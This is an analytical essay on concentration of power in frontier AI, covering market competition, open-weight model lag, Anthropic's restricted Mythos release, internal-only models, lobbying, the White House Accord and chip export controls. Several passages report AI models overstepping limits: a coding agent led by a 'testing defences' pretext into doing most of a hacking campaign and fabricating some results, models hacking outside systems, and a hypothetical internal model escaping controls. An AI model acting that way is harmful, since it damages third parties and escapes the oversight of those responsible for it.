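In May 2023 someone leaked a memo in which a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against competitors. Volunteers were improving open models quickly, and the researcher expected these models to catch up. The researcher was right that GPT-4's lead wouldn't last, but customers have since paid billions for closed models even though free ones were available.

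Prices and market concentration have both fallen steeply. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4 output by 92% in less than 20 months. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a model that costs 1% more to train is priced only about 0.43% higher, because providers spread the cost over more users. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell by more than half over the same three years.

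Low prices help customers and start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but they shrink the profit that has to pay for training frontier models. *Memory Scarcity* compares the likely result to the car market, with a few firms selling expensive frontier models to the minority who need them and cheap open models doing the routine work. Ordinary customers could then have plenty of choice even though only a few companies worked at the frontier.

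Rich companies can still enter the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 was among the top three in a popular ranking based on users' votes. In the second half of 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder and Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. These entries are good evidence against a monopoly but much weaker evidence that anyone can compete at the frontier, since each entrant had access to billions of dollars before it started.

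Followers can also save money by copying. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability without the trial and error that produced it. Developers can also work out a leader's methods from its product and publications. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) emphasizes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of less than $6 million, when Amodei had predicted runs of $5 to $10 billion by 2025–2026. The comparison is a bit unfair because the $6 million covers the final training run of the underlying model and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Even so, it's cheaper to follow an approach that another developer has already shown to work.

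Distillation is limited because the copier needs access to the better model's answers. A company can slow distillation by closing suspicious accounts, and can prevent it almost entirely by keeping the model to itself. If the companies with the best models do this, distillation becomes much less useful for catching up.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model of summer 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested its hacking ability in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

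Woodward and Rogoyski give results from two parts of the assessment. One used 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the program that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control, meaning the ability to run any code, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. In the other, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

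The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. The overall score also depends on a single set of 41 tasks. Open models may also do unusually badly at hacking compared with other subjects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. But the scores would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking.

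Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability instead. For each open model, he found the first public closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests. The lag is the number of days between the closed model's release and the publication of the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind |
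|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any open model, 337, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by then because 29 days had passed without a better open model.

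Whether the gap is shrinking is less clear. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the recent history of AI into three eras and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each new one. In their account, a closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, the others work out how, and the cycle starts again. This cycle fits the evidence well, but three eras are limited evidence for the halving, and Raschka's numbers go up and down without an obvious trend. Mozilla and Epoch AI both put the typical lag at around four months.

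Even in hacking, the lag is now a matter of months. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that the gap was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and finds that it has changed little since. By December, however, Anthropic had a more capable model than Mythos 5, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network.

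A lag of a few months may not matter much to a company that needs help with invoices, and the heavy use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests that many developers find them good enough. The same lag could matter a great deal to a laboratory racing to automate its own research. Raschka also warns that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lags he reports therefore measure how long a company has the best public model to itself, and its real lead could be longer.

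Publishing a model's weights doesn't mean everyone can run it. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would need about 18 H100 chips, which many companies but few households can rent. The supply of open models also depends on developers continuing to release them and governments allowing it. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

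### What competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its first report on these models in September 2023. It wanted developers to have access to data and computing power, customers to have a choice of open and closed models, and companies to deal fairly and make switching easy. By April 2024 the CMA was more worried about partnerships, having counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. In Korinek and Vipra's summary, it named three main risks: firms with essential inputs could restrict access to them, established companies could use their position in other markets to distort this market, and partnerships could extend the power of already dominant companies.

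In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had the power to demand the contracts, reported on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or a part of the developers' revenue, along with various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. Staff said the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, make it harder for the partners to leave each other, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors couldn't see. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

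The inquiries did little to undo the partnerships. Between 2024 and March 2025, the CMA examined Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. It decided that four of the five fell outside its merger powers and cleared the fifth, Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The developers themselves have loosened some ties by adding suppliers. Anthropic has also limited its partners' votes. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights, while its seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Any power a cloud company has over Anthropic probably comes more from contracts and chips than from shareholder votes.

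### What antitrust law can change

Antitrust law works well against particular deals. An authority can block a merger, treat the hiring of a start-up's whole staff as a merger, or challenge a contract that shuts out competitors. It might look at requests like the one OpenAI made in its October 2024 funding round, when it asked investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its competitors. Where a company has become hard to avoid, regulators can also make it serve similar customers on the same terms, as American law requires of electricity companies. Korinek and Vipra suggest such rules for AI in case it becomes as basic a service as electricity.

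Antitrust law can't lower the cost of building a frontier model. Suppose six firms share $60 billion of profit equally, and each spends its entire $10 billion on staying at the frontier. If a court split one firm in half, each half would earn $5 billion but still need $10 billion to keep up. Customers would have seven firms to choose from for a while, but only five could afford to build the next model. American law also doesn't punish a company for winning a market with a better product, which is how a laboratory with a research feedback loop would win.

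Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could weaken the loop by making leading companies share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools. Both measures go well beyond ordinary merger control, and both could give dangerous abilities to more people.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, partly because competing models may all run on the same company's cloud. He wants governments to fund public research capacity and make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. Easier switching would limit a cloud company's power over its existing customers. Public research capacity would help universities check the companies' claims, but a government that wanted its own frontier model would still have to pay as much as a company does to build one.

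## What can a company do with a model that others lack?

Having the best model gives a company power over other people only when they need the model and the company decides who gets it, on what terms, and how much outsiders learn about it. Anthropic provided the clearest example so far in April 2026, with a model that was unusually good at breaking into software.

### Who gets access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but didn't release it to the public. The model could find and exploit vulnerabilities, mistakes in software that let an attacker in. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reports that Mythos turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model managed two.

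Only members of a programme called Project Glasswing could use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said it restricted access because such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and software makers needed time to prepare. Anthropic may also have had to ration the model because it lacked chips. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* mentions that the company was short of computing power.

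People who were left out soon complained. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, call the decision to warn others laudable but object that Anthropic consulted no union, civil society group or AI accountability organisation. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that suppliers of the systems that run pumps, turbines and factories were annoyed too. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that even CISA, the US government's main cyber defence agency, had no access two weeks after the launch, although some other agencies did.

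Anthropic partly addressed this in June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says partners were chosen because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose 200 organisations, but it almost certainly excludes rural hospitals. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools, so the programme reached perhaps one in a thousand of them.

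A former CISA employee argues in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that Glasswing does nothing for small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals. This is slightly overstated, because a small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows. Anthropic also isn't solely to blame for the help these organizations lack. Many don't have staff who could use Mythos if they had it. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) points out that industrial equipment is hard to patch and describes deep cuts to CISA, the agency that might have helped them.

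The list also had commercial effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and both got the tool before most of their competitors. Amazon and Google, also on the list, supply Anthropic's chips and own part of the company. Anyone choosing the makers of the world's most widely used software would pick many of the same names, so their inclusion isn't evidence of favouritism. But Anthropic drew up the list, so an outsider who suspects favouritism has no independent body to ask.

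### The case for holding a model back

If a company releases a hacking model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start on the same day. An attacker only needs to find one flaw, but a defender also has to write a fix, test it and get millions of people to install it. A head start lets defenders do some of that work first. Security researchers have long given manufacturers a similar head start by telling them about individual flaws privately before publishing. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

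Releasing the model more widely would require safeguards that refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic wrote in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards that were good enough. They are hard to build because a request to find the weak point in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Another reason to limit the release at first is that the company can easily widen it later but cannot undo an attack.

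The value of the delay depends on how far ahead the model is. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller, cheaper, public models. But Aisle gave its models the relevant pieces of code, which made the task much easier than searching a whole operating system. Schneier on Security raises the better objection that Anthropic didn't publish how often Mythos reports a flaw that isn't there. Anthropic did report that outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings on 89% of 198 findings, but readers can't tell how many false alarms people discarded before that review. The number of flaws found is also a poor guide to the number fixed, since Anthropic names checking and patching as the bottleneck.

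Even so, the case for delay is strong, and the critics mostly accept it. They object to a private company alone deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Schneier's blog recommends independent audits, mandatory publication of performance figures, and paid access for academic and civil society researchers. Anthropic could accept all three and still keep the model from the public.

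The argument for restricting a model gets weaker as other developers catch up, which Anthropic expected to take six to twelve months. But the company then builds a better model, and the same argument applies to that one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 also went only to small groups of vetted organisations. The public can end up permanently behind the chosen partners even if each restriction is reasonable and temporary.

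### Models that stay inside the company

Glasswing's members could at least test Mythos and tell others what they found. Outsiders can't do that with a model that only its developer uses. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

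OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests. Neither company disputed in its reply that it has much stronger models than the public does.

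The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But part of the story is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models can also harm the public. They were behind some of the year's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

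Some people want the top companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products for business, science or mathematics rather than release them. This would keep a dangerous model away from criminals. It would also let the company decide which diseases, designs or theorems the model works on, and whether to sell the results or use them to compete with its own customers. By the three questions in Anthropic's constitution, Glasswing does fairly well on fairness and openness, because Anthropic announced it and named the launch partners. An undisclosed internal model does badly on openness, and accountability is difficult when nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

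### Governments that need a supplier

In April, the Trump administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk after a bitter dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The White House was also negotiating to use Anthropic's Mythos model in the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The administration had to bargain with a company it wanted to punish, so it depended on that company to some degree.

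In a July article for the Politeia Research Foundation, Emanuele Rossi argued that states still have political authority, regulatory power and control over armed force, but depend on technology they often neither develop nor own. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises Rossi's article, which begins with the G7 summit in France in June. Sam Altman held bilateral meetings there with heads of government, under a protocol that normally applies to states. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were central to the discussions about technology.

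Meetings are weak evidence of dependence, because presidents also meet many people they don't depend on. Whether a government could replace the supplier matters more. The United States had some choice in April, because OpenAI also had a restricted hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Its allies have less choice. Rossi notes that they depend on both an American company and the US government's permission, which it withdrew for two Anthropic models that June. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes talks about a group of "trusted partners" that could use the models despite American restrictions. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that the West is splitting into layers, with some allies getting broad access and others little or none.

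An ally could turn to Chinese models instead, but estimates of how far behind they are vary a lot. Rossi cites a US government estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own tests put the gap at about two months. Several countries would rather build something themselves. Tech Policy Press' *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies’ Widening Rift* names France, Canada and South Korea among those trying to become less dependent, and Canada promised public investment in AI infrastructure on June 4.

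### Writing the rules

AI companies also draft laws and pay to promote them. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI on June 2. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Altman met congressional leaders that week, just after a White House order on the subject and alongside a bipartisan draft bill. Congress therefore had a detailed proposal from a company it was considering regulating. Anthropic published its own proposals that month, and Amodei promised them "substantial financial backing" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He also credits Anthropic with helping to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures.

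Some of the money goes into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums are large enough to worry a member of Congress in a close race. But the two groups are on opposite sides, so their spending partly cancels out, and when a law they spent money on passes, the spending may not be the reason.

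A proposal's content is better evidence of whom it would benefit than its sponsor is. Under Anthropic's plan, qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and the government could block models that pose unacceptable risks. Those rules would bind Anthropic too, but they would cost a rich company less, relative to its resources, than a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. The plan could therefore benefit both the public and Anthropic.

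Legislators who want to know what an unreleased model can do have to ask the company that has it, or officials who have tested it. This gives the company an advantage that an oil or tobacco lobbyist doesn't have. The public can't easily check what the officials say. The administration had kept its voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models confidential, and in a coalition letter of September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to publish it.

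### The East India Company and the Gilded Age

Amodei compares AI companies with firms that captured a state or began to act like one, such as the East India Company and the big American businesses of the Gilded Age (the late nineteenth century).

The East India Company began in 1600 with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by the early 1800s it had an army of about 200,000. Many members of Parliament owned its shares. American companies had no comparable armies, but railway and oil money had great influence over the state legislatures, which chose US senators at the time. By around 1880, Standard Oil refined about 90% of the country's oil.

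AI companies are more like the large companies of the Gilded Age than like the East India Company. An AI company can become rich, hard to avoid and influential with officials without governing anyone, whereas the East India Company ruled territory and taxed people who had never agreed to deal with it. The East India Company also operated several months' sail from London, while the American AI companies and most of their data centres are within easy reach of American courts and police. One difference from the Gilded Age is that many software developers can switch models by editing a line of code, and Standard Oil's customers could not switch refineries that easily.

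In other respects the comparison is too reassuring. Parliament first seriously regulated the East India Company in 1773, and the Crown didn't take over its territories until 1858. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890, and the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil 21 years later. These responses took decades, while a frontier model is out of date within months. Both companies also needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, but an AI company might eventually need far fewer. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully "to either governments or companies", and wants checks on both.

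### Rivals, customers, staff and courts

Competitors shorten a company's lead, but they can also restrict access to their own models. Soon after Anthropic held back Mythos, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4-Cyber was too dangerous for general release. Two private access lists are better than one because an organisation that one company turns away can apply to the other, though a small water utility may still be on neither list.

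Customers can punish a company for a bad product by leaving, but they have little influence over a model that isn't for sale. A Glasswing partner might avoid criticising Anthropic in public because it worries about losing access to the next model, even if Anthropic never threatens to withhold it. No such threat has been reported.

Employees of frontier developers know things outsiders don't and are hard to replace, but they have less say over decisions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Scorah and Petras, who have founded organisations that support whistleblowers, argue that recent disclosures haven't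 slowed AI development because few laws back up those disclosures. Staff will also lose bargaining power if AI takes over more of their research.

Courts can act only when someone has broken a law and someone else is entitled to bring a case. American companies can usually choose their customers, so a hospital that Anthropic left off its list would have a weak case. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, gives courts slightly more grounds to act. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of such risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

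### A trust that can choose directors

Anthropic has an unusual internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. The directors can replace the chief executive, so the trustees have real but indirect power. They don't decide which companies may use Mythos, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without their consent.

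OpenAI's experience shows how such a body can fail. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. The staff proved to be a powerful check on the board rather than on the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees might do better, since their directors could learn from this example, but nobody will know until the trustees try to overrule a popular chief executive with a lot of money at stake. Amodei calls the Trust one such structure and wants the industry to look for mechanisms that go further.

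### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into outside systems.
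2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, with whom the company forms a partnership, checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes what they find.

A strength of the first layer is that it covers training, so it applies even to models that the company never releases. But suppose an auditor finds that an internal model can escape its controls. The auditor tells the board committee, which tells the managers to fix it. If they don't, the accord has no further step. It sets no penalty, names no government body that must receive the reports, and doesn't require the company to publish them. By contrast, a publicly traded company must publish its financial auditor's opinion, and a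 regulator can punish it for false accounts.

Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and praised the industry's self-policing. A public promise can still have some legal weight because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but a case would depend on someone outside the company learning that it had broken its promise. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as a success in itself, while Amodei called it only "a start".

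None of the four layers covers who gets access to a model, or what a company may do with one it keeps to itself. Anthropic's June proposal would go further on safety by letting the government block a model's deployment over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. But if "deployment" means only release to customers, a company could still use a blocked model for its own work.

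## What powers do governments have over chips, data and AI developers?

The White House Accord depends on companies keeping their word, but governments also have powers they can use without a company's agreement. They can refuse export licences, buy or merge records about millions of people, and bar a supplier from public contracts. Officials usually justify these powers on security grounds, which is a serious argument.

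### The security case

AI models already do useful work for spies. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent against about thirty companies and government bodies, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers told the model they were testing defences, then had it do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and the hackers had to check the model's results because some were fabricated. But the other software they used was simple and mostly free, so a less skilled group could try the same.

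Models are also improving quickly at this work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about a simulated attack on a company network. In 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. Their attacks were still fairly easy to detect, and most real break-ins exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. But about a week after that report, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

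A company that trains such a model must also guard the weights, because a thief could use them without paying for the training. Copying a file as large as Kimi K3's would take a little over three hours at one gigabit per second. In 2024, researchers at the think tank RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that companies would need government help to defend against the most capable states.

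In June 2026 Amodei extended the argument to rivalry between states. He imagines a data centre with AI equivalent to 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and making drones, and still have 70 million left. A country three years behind, he writes, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A dictatorship that built such AI first might dominate its neighbours and make its rule at home permanent.

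Amodei therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join once they met the same standards, and he hopes all of them eventually would.

If a lead of a few years could decide a war, a government that waited for proof would act too late. But nobody has yet built the "country of geniuses in a data centre" that Amodei describes, and the company he runs would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Adam Thierer raises a different objection in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials who manage a technology end up choosing which firms and technical solutions deserve support,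 and he prefers general regulation and broad taxes. But he mainly opposes government ownership, and a government can restrict chip exports without owning or directing any AI company.

### How chip controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department writes the rules and decides on licences. Since October 2022, it has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, to China.

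US export rules identify an advanced chip mainly by a performance score, the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 990 × 16, or about 15,840. Under rules from October 2023, any data centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and so do some lower-scoring ones. Nvidia designed a chip for Chinese customers, the H20, with a score of about 2,370, just below one of the lower cut-offs (2,400). In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

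Chips are much easier to control than software. Research cited by Akimitsu gives four reasons: officials can detect large amounts of compute, sellers can deny it to a buyer, anyone can count it, and very few companies make the parts. American law also applies to factories abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad with certain American technology can need an American licence, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. In 2020 the US government used this rule to stop TSMC in Taiwan from making advanced chips for Huawei.

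Akimitsu also draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a country at the centre of a network can watch the traffic as well as cut it off. Export licensing allows both, because officials can refuse a licence, and even when they grant one, they learn from the application who is buying chips and what for.

A fair licensing system would apply published technical limits to every seller, give reasons for refusals and keep money out of the decision. Recent American practice falls well short of this. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200 chip for a 25% cut. A payment to the US Treasury doesn't reduce any danger from China having the H200. Bargaining over licences also lets officials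 give better terms to friendly companies and delay licences for critics.

Diplomacy affects enforcement too. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

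### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely and blocked sales to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could each import chips with a combined performance score of 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security conditions could exceed that limit. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

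The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Poland, a NATO ally, had good reason to be offended. But a published limit at least treats every country in a group alike. The administration replaced the rule with negotiations, in which a government's access to chips can depend on its investments in the United States or its relations with the president.

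### Rented chips and the bills in Congress

For years, US export controls covered shipments of chips but not rentals, so a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, effective immediately. ABC News reported that foreign data centres serving companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the department considers diversion more likely there.

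Congress wants to put stricter controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to drop. The text of the annual defence bill, released on December 8, contains three chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains how they would work. A separate bill on remote access has passed the House.

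| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | In the House text of the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock checks for AI chips sent abroad | In the House text of the defence bill |
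| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match US limits on chipmaking equipment for China | In the House text, in a softer form |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet | Passed by the House; the defence bill would also require a licensing rule for remote access |

None of these was law by December 9, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In 2025, lobbying led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got a similar measure removed from that year's bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Megaspeed affair has since made such lobbying much harder.

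The right to block licences would let Congress check presidential bargaining. Congress would have to use it openly and within 30 days, which is a short time to judge a complicated sale. Chip tracking can be fairly harmless if it shows only which country a chip is in. But software that also reported what a customer was running would let the US government, or Nvidia, see into competitors' work.

Amodei supports the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills, but MATCH fits awkwardly with his coalition, in which each country keeps full authority over its own affairs. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and MATCH would give the Netherlands 150 days to give up part of that trade. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that Beijing had called the American measures a threat to global supply chains. China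 has an interest in making that claim, but a Dutch minister might well agree with it.

### Buying and merging personal data

Since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, American police have usually needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of where a customer has been. Federal agencies have taken the view that the decision doesn't stop them from buying similar records from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it had bought Americans' phone location data and searched it without a warrant. The House passed a bill in 2024 to end such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei also wants Congress to close this loophole.

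Government agencies also hold a lot of data. The US Privacy Act of 1974 limits what they can share with one another, but it has broad exceptions. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers between their databases, officially to find waste and fraud. The tax authority then agreed to help immigration officers find people, using addresses that immigrants had given to pay their taxes. The officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the tax authority supplied around 47,000 before a federal judge blocked the policy that November.

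AI makes such collections far more useful, because until recently governments had more data than their staff could read. Suppose an analyst needs a day to compile everything the government knows about one person. Files on a million people would take 4,000 analysts a year, at 250 working days each. If a model could prepare each file for a dollar, the whole job would cost $1 million. A model can also infer facts that nobody wrote down, such as someone's religion from where their phone is on Fridays or Sundays.

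A program that tries to identify dangerous people will also make mistakes. In a country of 250 million adults, 25,000 of whom are planning violence, a program might correctly flag 99% of those 25,000 and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 24,750 dangerous people and almost 2.5 million harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred people on the list would belong there. That list is a poor starting point for police who want to prevent attacks, but a government that wants to intimidate its opponents may not mind the errors.

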